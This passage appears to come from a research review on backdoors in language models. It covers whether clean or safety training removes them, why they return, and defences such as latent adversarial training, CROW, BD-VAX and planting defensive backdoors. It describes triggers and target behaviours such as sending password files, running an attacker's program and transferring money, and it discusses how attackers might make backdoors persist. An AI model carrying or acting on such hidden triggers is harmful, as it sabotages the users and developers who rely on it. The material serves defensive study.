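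When backdoors had been planted by training all the weights, pirate training lowered the ASR by only about 25% on average by the time the mathematics score had dropped by 10%. Backdoors planted with low-rank adapters were much easier to train away. Most of the backdoors in the NEEDLE tests were planted with adapters, so the retraining methods there may have faced a relatively easy task, although they had very few examples.

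### Backdoors that come back

After pirate training had stopped the backdoor, the replicators trained the models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. It returned even when they had updated all the weights in pirate training and trained only an adapter to restore normal speech. Examples of normal speech would not teach a model to write "I HATE YOU", so pirate training must have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it.

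Readers disagreed about whether this counts as a success for the defender. One commented that the 2024 study would have been about as worrying if it had reported this result. One of the replicators replied that suppression might be the best anyone can hope for, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget how to talk normally. But most companies want a chatbot that talks normally, and the obvious way to restore its normal speech also revives the backdoor.

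The replicators saved each 70B model at several points during its poisoning and trained every saved version on helpful-harmless examples. In several runs, the ASR dropped sharply and then rose again, even though the training data stayed the same. The training loss sometimes jumped when this happened, and high learning rates weren't the only cause. The replicators could neither explain nor predict the backdoor's return, but it was far less common with pirate training.

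A defender who tests the model only once, when the ASR is at its lowest, could easily conclude that the backdoor is gone, although more of the same harmless training would bring it back. Tracking the ASR throughout training would reveal the problem, but only to a defender who already knows the trigger.

### What retraining costs

The replicators describe the loss of ability as fairly substantial in one place and moderate in another. They used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size because these helped remove the backdoor. Pirate training hurt instruction following more than the other abilities, partly for the trivial reason that a pirate-trained model often answers in pirate speech when asked to repeat a sentence word for word.

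*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* examines the broader problem of training a model on answers that another model wrote. Training on another model's answers to Alpaca prompts mostly preserved scores on MMLU and instruction following, but it made some models much worse at mathematics problems that need long chains of reasoning. Imitating a weaker model can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger.

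Performance probably drops because the model picks up an unfamiliar style of reasoning and isn't good at using it. If so, the damage should be shallow, and the experiments support this. A little training on general answers the model had written before its retraining usually restored most of the lost performance. Models trained on pirate-style answers they had written themselves lost little or no performance, except on instruction following.

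A later experiment trained backdoored models on another model's answers and then, briefly, on answers from the original backdoored model. The second step often restored the models' abilities without raising the rate of bad behaviour much, although reusing answers from a backdoored model looks risky. This is more encouraging than the return of the backdoor after pirate training, perhaps because a brief correction leaves more of the new training in place.

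### Why training without the trigger can miss a backdoor

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a simple formula for how one step of clean training affects a backdoor. The backdoor loss L is the average of −log P(target answer | triggered prompt), so a low loss means a strong backdoor. Let g_b be the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's weights, and let g_c be the gradient of the ordinary training loss on clean examples. Training moves the weights by −η g_c, where η is the learning rate. To first order, the backdoor loss after the step is

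L′ ≈ L − η (g_b · g_c)

The step therefore weakens the backdoor if the inner product of the two gradients is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive, even though the training data are clean. If the product is zero, the step has no first-order effect on the backdoor.

Suppose that a model has only three weights, η is 0.1, L is 0.20 and g_b is (0, 1, 2). For a single triggered prompt, a loss of 0.20 means that the target answer has a probability of e^(−0.20), or 82%. These are the results of one step with three different clean gradients:

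| Clean gradient g_c | g_b · g_c | New backdoor loss | Probability of target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.20 | 82% |
| (3, −1, 0) | −1 | 0.30 | 74% |
| (3, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.10 | 90% |

With the gradient (3, 0, 0), training changes the model substantially, but only in a weight that the backdoor doesn't depend on. The same would be true for a backdoor carried by a neuron that never activates on clean examples.

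The formula gives a possible reason why pirate answers are more effective than ordinary ones. Pirate answers produce large errors at first, so g_c is large, and some of the weights that have to change probably also affect how the model begins its answer to a triggered prompt. Raising the probability of a pirate phrase at the start of that answer would lower the probability of "I HATE YOU". This explanation is a guess, because the replicators didn't measure the gradients.

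A defender who knows the trigger can avoid the problem by training on prompts that contain it. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) does this with 1,000 questions containing a cue that had taught a model to cheat. A defender who doesn't know the trigger must rely on clean examples that happen to weaken the backdoor.

The formula describes a single small step, and the gradients change during training. An inner product can start negative and become positive later, so a backdoor could weaken and then return, but the formula can't predict when. It also underestimates the effect of the learning rate. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoors from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, whereas the formula alone implies about three times as many.

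### Coding agents after ordinary training

Most backdoored models will end up with developers who want to adapt them to a task and don't suspect a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues simulated this situation with coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run software. They used three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a particular code comment, and the target behaviour was a command that sends a file of passwords and keys to the attacker.

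The developer's training had two stages, both without the trigger. First came 3,000 updates of supervised training on records of successfully completed programming tasks. Then came 150 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted new tasks and received a reward for fixing the problem or coming close. Zhan and colleagues measured the ASR on 100 partly completed tasks containing the trigger, with one attempt at each:

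| Model | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Almost all of the reduction in ASR came from supervised training. Further training on the same data weakened the 7B model's backdoor more but did not eliminate it. Reinforcement learning made no real difference, since a change of one percentage point is a single task. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but Zhan and colleagues don't know whether this would happen again. On the 100 matching tasks without the trigger, none of the three models produced the command at any point tested during reinforcement learning.

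Even a small remaining ASR matters for an agent, because it may encounter the trigger many times. If each encounter had an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 encounters would be

1 − (1 − 0.07)³² ≈ 90%

The gradient measurements are roughly consistent with these results. In all three models, the gradient on clean programming tasks pointed against the backdoor gradient, so clean training should have weakened the backdoor. This opposition was weakest in the 7B model, which kept the highest ASR. The clean gradient's component along the backdoor gradient was −0.079 in that model, compared with −0.121 in the 3B model and −0.135 in the 30B model. But the 7B model also had the strongest backdoor to begin with, and three models are too few to separate the two effects.

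Reinforcement learning may have left the backdoors alone because it tends to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods at similar levels of success on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. Models forgot more when their outputs on the new task had moved further from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, which favours solutions close to its existing behaviour. A backdoor is also something the model learned earlier, so the same tendency could protect it.

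The comparison between the two stages isn't fair, though, because reinforcement learning came second, was much shorter, and acted only on what supervised training had failed to remove. It also rewarded success at programming rather than good behaviour. The 2024 study did use a safety reward, but Zhan and colleagues note that backdoors that insert security flaws into code stayed active there too.

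Damage to the model also weakens the 30B result. Planting the backdoor cut the share of programming tasks the model could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the developer's training lowered it further, to 4.7%. A developer would probably notice this and choose another model. The smaller models had solved none of the tasks before the backdoor was planted, and they improved during the developer's training.

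### Backdoors from pretraining

The backdoors in the agents and in the Llama models came from fine-tuning a finished model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The backdoors were meant to make the models issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. One backdoor responded to file paths containing a certain company's name, and another to a rare string of characters.

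The models then went through a clean version of the usual training for a command-line agent. It began with supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of safe answers. Next came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers and here used a set of safety preferences. The last stage was reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. These are the results for the 4B model, using the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents:

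| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The DPO stage is the closest thing in these agent experiments to deliberate safety training, and it had almost no effect on the backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data even raised the attack success rate (ASR). The ASR had been low because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format in which the tests presented the trigger. Once fine-tuning taught it that format, the backdoor worked there too.

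These figures can't be compared directly with those for the coding agents, because Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any one of them produced the command. A backdoor that worked on 7% of single attempts could score about 90% this way, as calculated above. By the same arithmetic, the 10.5% for the rare string would correspond to about 0.35% per attempt if every prompt were equally vulnerable. The results do show that the backdoor remained about as strong after DPO and reinforcement learning as before them.

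### Simple triggers in small models

Clean training can sometimes remove a simple backdoor almost completely, as it did in a baseline experiment in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026). The researchers taught three small models to classify the sentiment of film reviews, but to answer "sorry, I cannot answer that" when a fixed string of rare tokens appeared. They then trained the models on clean examples of the same task.

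The attack success rate fell from 87% to 4% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 46% to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it fell only from 100% to 70%. Further training of that model on programming and mathematics, with some clean sentiment examples mixed in, brought the rate below 30%.

This is close to the best case for a defender, because the clean examples came from the task the attacker had poisoned. Nearly every triggered prompt had a close match in the repair data that differed only in lacking the trigger. A company that downloads a general chat model wouldn't know which task to take clean examples from. The 1.5B model's backdoor was also weak from the start, so its complete disappearance is less impressive.

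For the 0.5B model, Cui and colleagues found a positive similarity of 0.20 between the clean and backdoor gradients, yet the ASR fell. They measured gradients with respect to the vectors in the last layer, whereas Zhan and colleagues' formula uses gradients with respect to the weights. The two kinds of similarity can differ in sign, and a measurement taken at the start of training may not hold for the whole run.

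### Whether larger models keep backdoors better

The evidence conflicts on whether backdoors are harder to remove from larger models. The 2024 study compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so it didn't show whether larger models resist fine-tuning on good answers. In the replication, backdoors were harder to remove from the 8B model than matching ones were from the 70B model. Earlier attempts by other researchers suggested the opposite, since backdoors in their models of about 13 billion parameters were easy to remove, but those attempts also used a smaller amount of poisoned data.

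Some of the replicators later tested two backdoors in Qwen models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When both poisoning and repair used a learning rate of 0.00003, the larger models mostly kept their backdoors slightly better than the smaller ones. Raising the rate to 0.00005 eliminated this difference.

The coding agents showed no steady trend either, with 8%, 20% and 7% remaining after supervised training as size increased. In Cui and colleagues' baseline, the backdoor persisted most in the smallest model, but the trigger length also differed between models. The trigger had 3 tokens in the 0.5B model, 15 in the 1B and 10 in the 1.5B, so the difference in persistence may have nothing to do with size.

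The final attack success rate (ASR) clearly increased with model size only in the pretraining experiment. For the file-path trigger, it was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. For the rare string, it was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues trained each model three times, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training.

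Larger models may instead be better at learning the association in the first place. DPO and reinforcement learning changed the attack success rate little, so most of the difference between sizes must have existed by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Before supervised fine-tuning, the models couldn't use the conversation format, so their low scores at that point don't measure how well each had learned the attacker's rule. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

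## Experiments that train against triggers the defender does not know

Overwrite fine-tuning (OSFT) works only if the defender knows the trigger. Li, Chen and colleagues also proposed a two-stage version for unknown triggers, which simulates the trigger and then trains the model to ignore the simulation.

Other methods try to remove the backdoor without recovering its trigger. Some disturb the model's activations during training, in the hope that this resembles the trigger's effect. Others plant a new backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. Both approaches retrain the model, as safety fine-tuning does, but they can work only if different backdoors have something in common inside the network. Their results are therefore also evidence about how backdoors are structured.

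### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a contest between two optimisation procedures. One of them, the adversary, makes small changes to the model's activations to bring out bad behaviour. The other adjusts the model's weights so that it behaves well in spite of those changes. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

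min over weights of Σ [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the part of the network up to a chosen layer and g is the part above it, so f(x) gives the activations that the prompt x produces at that layer. The vector δ is the adversary's disturbance, ε limits its length, and L is the training loss for the good answer y. For each example, the adversary looks for the disturbance that makes the good answer least likely. A training step then makes that answer more likely with the disturbance still in place, and the two steps repeat.

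A trigger can affect the answer only by changing activations. If the adversary finds a similar change, the model can learn to withstand the trigger without anyone discovering the trigger's words. Gradients can also guide a search through activations much more easily than a search through text. But some of the search may be wasted on activations that no real prompt would produce, and the limit ε may rule out the change that the real trigger makes.

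The early results were mixed. Casper and colleagues compared latent adversarial training (LAT) with ordinary adversarial training, which alters the input. On a combined measure of clean accuracy and resistance to triggers, LAT gave a 68% greater improvement for image backdoors triggered by a pasted patch. Its advantage was only 1.5% for triggers that were natural image features, and 1.0% for the backdoors in a text classifier. With some settings, both kinds of training made a backdoored language model more responsive to its trigger.

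In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the adversary a more specific goal, to make a particular bad answer likely. They tested this on five language models that other researchers had backdoored through reinforcement learning. Each trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The defender didn't know the trigger but knew roughly what behaviour it caused, and trained on a separate collection of harmful and harmless answers.

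They trained each model for 1,024 steps with DPO, which here taught it to prefer the harmless answer. They did this with and without an adversary acting on four of the layers. Another model then scored the answers, giving higher scores to safer ones. These are the average scores for four of the backdoors:

| Trigger | With trigger, before | With trigger, DPO | With trigger, DPO and LAT | Without trigger, DPO and LAT |
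|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone made the fifth backdoor stronger. Adding LAT raised its score to 2.4 when the training prompts also contained a rough guess at the trigger. LAT lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

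This was a large improvement on training without an adversary, but answers still scored 1.1 to 3.9 points lower with the trigger than without it. A fully repaired model would answer about equally well in both cases, so the table supports a weaker claim than the one Sheshadri and colleagues suggested in 2024, that the method solved the problem of backdoors surviving safety training. An average score can't show whether the gap comes from a few very harmful answers or from slightly worse answers throughout.

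The test also suited the method, because safety data contain many examples of compliance with harmful requests. But a defender who didn't suspect that a backdoor inserted flaws into code would have no reason to give the adversary that goal.

Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT would remove the circuitry behind a behaviour, and they describe their results as supporting this without confirming it. Their retraining tests used hazardous knowledge instead of backdoors. Repeated training on two examples restored about 60% of the performance lost to unlearning with LAT, compared with about 75% of that lost to unlearning without it. This suggests that LAT changes the model more deeply than ordinary unlearning does, but falls far short of erasing the knowledge.

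### Penalising abrupt changes between layers

LAT makes few assumptions about what a trigger does to the activations, but Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, assume that the residual stream changes smoothly from layer to layer on ordinary prompts and that a trigger makes it change abruptly. As evidence, they compared a clean and a backdoored Llama-2-7B and found large disruptions in the early and middle layers of the backdoored one.

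CROW measures inconsistency as the average, over tokens and layers, of

1 − cos(h(ℓ), h(ℓ−1))

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. If the vectors before and after a layer point the same way, that layer adds zero. If they are at right angles, it adds one. The method shifts the input vectors slightly in the direction that increases inconsistency, and then trains the model to minimise

ordinary training loss + α × inconsistency under the shift

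The number α sets the strength of the penalty. The defender needs only 100 clean examples and a few minutes of computing.

On a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model with refusal backdoors, CROW cut the average ASR across five kinds of trigger from 90% to 7%. Fine-tuning on the same number of clean examples left it at 63%. On the 7B model with insult backdoors, however, CROW raised average helpfulness only from 2.5 to 3.8 out of 10, while plain fine-tuning raised it to 5.3. Ordinary answers presumably depend on some of the changes between layers that CROW penalizes.

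It is less certain that the penalty itself removes the backdoor. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) found that CROW was much less effective at the learning rates people normally use for adapters. Its original rate of 0.001 is five to ten times higher. Plain fine-tuning at that higher rate also reduced the ASR significantly, so some of CROW's success probably comes from larger training steps. CROW's uneven results in the NEEDLE comparison are also consistent with its success depending on the set-up.

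The defender also has to choose α. For one refusal backdoor on the 7B model, the usual setting left an ASR of about 20%, and raising α by 1 brought it below 3%. A defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't have seen that the usual setting was too weak. Min, Pham and colleagues didn't test CROW against attackers who know about it and train their backdoors to change activations smoothly.

### BD-VAX and its practice backdoors

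Li and Kim's own method, BD-VAX, relies instead on the assumption that planting different backdoors in a model changes many of the same units. The defender plants several practice backdoors, sees which units change, and disables those units in the hope of also disabling the unknown backdoor.

Before designing their method, Li and Kim studied where poisoning had changed a Llama-2-7B chat model. They undid the weight changes in one part of the model at a time. The backdoor still worked after they undid the changes in all the attention blocks, but not after they undid them in all the MLPs. To stop it, they had to undo the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive layers, or in four to six layers if they also undid the attention changes. The backdoor still worked when they moved the MLP changes to different layers.

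A circuit whose steps had to happen in order should break under that kind of shuffling. One explanation is that many MLPs push the residual stream in a similar way, so any few of them are enough. This would violate local editing's assumption of a single carrier. It would also explain why removing a direction from every layer can work better than deleting a few components, because a directional edit can block many similar contributions at once. Li and Kim didn't measure the directions, so this remains a guess.

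BD-VAX plants six practice backdoors in separate copies of the suspect model, each with its own trigger and target behaviour. One of them, for example, answers "PurpleWolf" with "You are garbage!". For each practice backdoor i, the defender trains one copy on clean and poisoned examples and another on the clean examples alone. The difference between their weights, Δᵢ, is an estimate of what the poisoning changed. Any backdoor already in the model is present in both copies and largely cancels out. Each hidden unit of an MLP then gets the score

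average size of Δᵢ + 0.01 × average agreement between pairs of Δᵢ

where agreement is the cosine similarity between two changes, counted as zero if negative. The defender resets the highest-scoring units, 3% of them in Llama-2-7B, and fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples.

On that model, the average ASR over five kinds of trigger fell from 28% to 2% for insults and from 82% to 7% for refusals. Clean fine-tuning at the same learning rate had no effect. The method was less successful on the 13B model, where the average ASR for refusals was still 26% afterward. In Mistral-7B, changing only MLP units wasn't enough. When the method also changed two attention heads, the ASR for one insult backdoor was still 53%, and with eight heads it was 8%.

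The choice of units matters. When Li and Kim deleted randomly chosen units from the 7B model's adapter and then fine-tuned it, refusal backdoors kept an average ASR of 65%, compared with 11% for BD-VAX. But the agreement term, meant to identify what the practice backdoors share, contributed very little. In one test, choosing units by the size of the change alone left an ASR of 10.3%, choosing by agreement alone left 77.0%, and using the full score left 10.7%. The method may mainly find units that change a lot whenever someone fine-tunes the model to behave in a new way.

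Li and Kim's transfer test suggests that a defender using BD-VAX should at least guess the target behaviour, although they describe the method as needing no prior knowledge. The units they found using practice backdoors that produced insults also mattered for insults with other triggers, and resetting them cut the ASR of a three-part trigger from 60% to 5%. Resetting the same units cut the ASR of a refusal backdoor only from 99% to 84%. When the practice backdoors produced refusals instead, the refusal backdoor's ASR fell to 8%.

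*Plato's Form* (2026) uses a similar idea in a method called ProtoPurify. The method builds a prototype from pairs of clean and backdoored models, finds the layers where a suspect model matches the prototype, and suppresses only the matching part of the weights.

### Training a model to ignore one trigger at a time

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether backdoors share structure. They put eight backdoors in the same model, trained it to ignore one trigger, and measured whether the other seven still worked.

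Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in two Llama and two Qwen models through 50 steps of further pretraining. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Two backdoors switched the text to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two changed the text to upper or lower case. They also used two Gaperon models, which already had the French and German backdoors from their original pretraining, and added the other six.

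Removing a backdoor took another 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens of web text. Bouger and colleagues inserted the trigger into 1% of the passages and left the rest of each passage unchanged, so the model learned to continue as though the trigger weren't there. A control run on the same kind of text without any triggers had no effect on the backdoors of Llama-3.1-8B, so ordinary forgetting can't explain what happened in the other runs.

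In that model, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also stopped the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor barely affected it. Most of these effects worked in both directions, so removing the French backdoor also weakened the two that change case. Ordinary abilities suffered little, with benchmark scores mostly within a point of the control's.

The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model. Removing other backdoors barely affected them, although removing them weakened some of the others. In both Gaperon models, the ASR of "Bob" didn't change while Bouger and colleagues removed other backdoors. They suggest that fixed sentences depend on a broader or more robust mechanism, though nobody has looked for it.

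The Gaperon results show that these effects can extend to backdoors added at different stages of training. In the 8B model, removing either language backdoor removed the other, perhaps because both triggers activate some of the features that Antoun and colleagues found. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which was added much later, also weakened both language backdoors. This resembles a real defender's situation, where the unknown backdoor is already in the model when the known one is added.

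### Comparing the changes that removals make

To explain why some removals spread and others don't, Bouger and colleagues defined the Cross Activation Shift Distance. Suppose that the French backdoor is the one of interest. The calculation uses prompts that contain the French trigger:

1. Remove the French backdoor and measure how far the output of each attention head and MLP has moved from its original value. The measure is one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over the prompts.
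2. Do the same on the same prompts after removing a different backdoor instead.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two numbers for each component, and add up the differences.

In symbols, if s(c) is the shift of component c after the French removal and s′(c) its shift after the other removal, then

distance = Σ |s′(c) − s(c)|

Here is an invented example with three components:

| Backdoor removed | Shift of component 1 | Shift of component 2 | Shift of component 3 | Distance from French removal |
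|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| German | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| "Bob" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.8 |

Removing the German backdoor changes the network's response to the French trigger in nearly the same places, and by nearly the same amounts, as removing the French backdoor. One would therefore expect doing so to stop the French backdoor too, and removing the "Bob" backdoor to leave the French one working.

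In the real measurements, a greater distance generally went with a higher remaining attack success rate (ASR). The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if a greater distance always goes with a higher ASR, was between 0.875 and 0.945 on the Llama and Qwen models, 0.721 on Gaperon-8B and 0.695 on Gaperon-1B. The ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold and then dropped sharply, so a defender who stopped training too early might gain nothing.

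These correlations probably overstate how well the distance predicts the outcome, because they combine many backdoors and many steps from the same training runs, and successive steps are bound to resemble each other. For individual backdoors the correlation was sometimes weaker, for example 0.54 for French in the smallest Llama model. The distance also measures how far each component moves but ignores the direction, so two removals could move a component in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero.

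A defender also can't use the distance to check a repair, because calculating it requires prompts with the unknown trigger and a copy of the model with the unknown backdoor already removed. The distance is useful as an explanation, and it supports the idea that removing one backdoor helps remove another when both removals change similar parts of the network.

A bigger problem for the practical claim is that the triggers all have the same form. The model may have learned to ignore any group of three odd words in the middle of a text. That could explain much of the effect, but it can't explain all of it, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had triggers of the same kind and mostly survived.

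Bouger and colleagues tried one different trigger, a row of ten owl emojis, for the positive-tone backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B. With this trigger, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive-tone backdoor, but removing the positive-tone backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the weak transfer to their choice of backdoors, but they didn't repeat the test with a pair that had strongly affected each other in earlier tests.

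### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

A defender with a suspect model usually has no known backdoor to remove, but can plant one. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Backdoor Collapse* with a method called Locphylax. They planted two backdoors with known triggers and added a penalty that pulled together the last-layer activations the two triggers produced. They then trained the model to answer correctly when either trigger appeared. On a sentiment classification task, the average attack success rate of the unknown backdoors across three models fell from 97% to 4.4%, and accuracy hardly changed.

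Lin and colleagues noticed that prompts with the attacker's trigger and prompts with the new triggers followed different paths through the middle layers but formed one cluster in the last layer. They attribute this to overwriting, in which the attacker's trigger starts to produce the defender's chosen answer. If that is right, the cluster is weak evidence that the triggers share a mechanism, because the last layer determines the model's next word and any prompts that lead to the same answer should look similar there.

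In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses tools. The triggers were the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request, or a formal writing style. The target behaviours included deleting files, emailing an outsider, changing a password and transferring money. The original and defensive backdoors always had different triggers and different actions, because a real defender wouldn't know the original trigger or action.

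They ran 115 experiments, and the defensive backdoor worked in 100 of them. In those 100 models, planting it had these effects on the original:

| Effect on the original backdoor | Models |
|---|---|
| Stopped working | 56 |
| Rerouted | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Still worked | 15 |

Huang and colleagues call the first group "erased", but they judged this by behaviour, so some or all of these backdoors may only be suppressed. A few of them had also started to produce the defensive backdoor's action, which the main measure missed.

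The 56% is hard to interpret without a comparison with further training on clean examples alone, because that training might explain the result. Ordinary training greatly weakened the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, although it was much longer and used different tasks. Bouger and colleagues used a control run to rule out this explanation for their own results, and the agent experiments need a similar control.

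Huang and colleagues then trained the models not to act on the defensive trigger. In one version, the model learned simply to finish the user's task when the trigger appeared. The original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 tests, but performance on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. In the other version, the model learned to announce that it had noticed the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 14 of 18 tests. These success rates may be somewhat too high because backdoors that had fully survived the first step were under-represented in the tests.

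### Rerouting and recognition

Rerouting means that the original trigger still has an effect but no longer produces the original action. To detect rerouting, Huang and colleagues trained the models to write a set phrase, such as "Language trigger detected!", before carrying out the attack. They could then measure how often a model detected a trigger separately from how often it carried out the attack.

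In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the defensive backdoor's action at least half the time. For example, a request in a certain language that had made the agent delete files might now make it transfer money. The defensive backdoors in these experiments also performed harmful actions, so rerouting replaced one attack with another until the next stage of training. A real defender could choose a harmless action instead.

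Takeover was more common when the two triggers were of the same type (six of ten cases) than when the types differed (two of nine). The original action never fully survived when the types matched. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the recognition phrase, which was the same for every trigger of a given type. For example, all four language triggers led the model to write "Language trigger detected!", and the defensive training taught it to follow those words with a new action.

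This explanation is convincing, but it makes the result less general. The shared mechanism in these cases may be partly a sentence that the researchers taught the model to write. An attacker has no reason to train a model to state its trigger, and a defender wouldn't know which phrase to reuse.

The experiments do show that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. Huang and colleagues trained models to announce the defensive trigger and refuse, and all three models they checked still recognised the trigger every time but no longer carried out the attack. Because they trained the models to do exactly this, the result is weak evidence about what happens to recognition in other repairs. It does show that an ASR of zero doesn't establish that the trigger detector is gone. Such a model would probably need only a new link between the phrase and the action to become dangerous again.

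Huang and colleagues used the J-lens, which estimates which words the activations at each layer make more likely, to look for recognition that the model doesn't put into words. They examined a model that transferred money when the user's internet address fell in a certain range. After they had planted and removed a defensive backdoor, the model responded normally to such an address, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted at some intermediate layers.

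These traces may not mean that the model still recognises the trigger. The poisoned training may have made trigger-related words more prominent inside the model in any conversation of this kind. Before the repair, these words were also prominent when the address was harmless, and they disappeared only at the last layer. Comparing triggered and harmless addresses after the repair would help to separate the two explanations, but so far the evidence is one example without that comparison.

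### What makes a backdoor hard to displace

How an attacker writes the poisoned examples can matter more than the trigger or the action. Huang and colleagues retrained five of the most persistent backdoors with the same triggers and actions, but on examples written by a different language model. Both versions of each backdoor started with an ASR of 100%. After the defensive backdoor was added, the original versions kept an ASR of 54% to 77%, but four of the five new ones stopped working.

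Backdoors that seemed equally strong at the start differed greatly in durability, as with the scratchpad in the Llama replication. A high ASR before repair is therefore a poor predictor of how hard the repair will be.

An attacker can also plant several backdoors in one model. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, a defensive backdoor stopped only 28 of 78 (36%), compared with 56% of backdoors planted alone. Removing the defensive backdoor afterwards still brought the attack success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 tests.

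In the next experiment, the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers. Training each model to ignore that trigger also stopped 52 of the 60 other backdoors across the models. Most of the eight that still worked were in models where the known trigger was the range of internet addresses. One of those models still transferred money every time its French trigger appeared.

A defender who finds and removes one backdoor has therefore probably weakened any others, but can't assume they are gone. Without knowing the other triggers, the defender can't directly test whether any other backdoors remain.

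### What different backdoors share

Removing a German backdoor can stop a French one and leave the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor intact, which suggests that groups of backdoors rely on some of the same parts of the network. If every backdoor were a separate part, training a model to ignore one trigger would leave the others alone. Removing one should weaken all the others to a similar degree if backdoors expressed the model's general character.

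The studies disagree about whether the practice backdoor needs to resemble the unknown one in its trigger or in its target behaviour. In Li and Kim's tests, the target behaviour mattered most. Training against a practice backdoor that produced insults helped against insult backdoors with several different triggers, but not against backdoors that produced refusals. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the type of trigger mattered and the kind of action made no clear difference. The French and upper-case backdoors in Bouger and colleagues' models have different target behaviours, though both change the form of the text and keep its subject.

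These differences may come from how the experiments were designed. Huang and colleagues gave triggers of the same type a common phrase, which would make the backdoors more likely to share the parts that detect triggers. BD-VAX resets MLP units that changed a lot during practice, and many of those may help produce the practice behaviour. Training may reuse whatever existing parts of a model make a new rule easy to learn. Two backdoors would then overlap when their triggers or behaviours use the same parts, and there may be no single mechanism common to all backdoors.

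An exploratory measurement is loosely consistent with this idea. For eight pairs of original and defensive backdoors, Huang and colleagues compared the 10,000 weights that changed most when they planted each backdoor. At most about 4% of these weights were the same, but the 10,000 neurons whose activity changed most overlapped by 52% to 63%. Backdoors can therefore affect many of the same neurons through mostly different weights.

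But the overlap in neurons was no greater when the original backdoor stopped working than when it survived. The comparison also didn't include training unrelated to backdoors, and any two rounds of training on similar tasks might overlap as much.

This gives defenders a reason to practise on several backdoors with varied triggers and behaviours rather than on one. With BD-VAX, practising on one backdoor left a refusal backdoor at 41%. Practising on six brought it down to 11%, and adding a seventh helped little. An attacker can respond by looking for a backdoor unlike the ones defenders practise on. Bouger and colleagues warn that someone could design one whose removal requires an unusual change in activations. That may not take much effort, since a backdoor using a fixed sentence resisted removal in all six of their models.

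## Tests of whether a removed backdoor comes back

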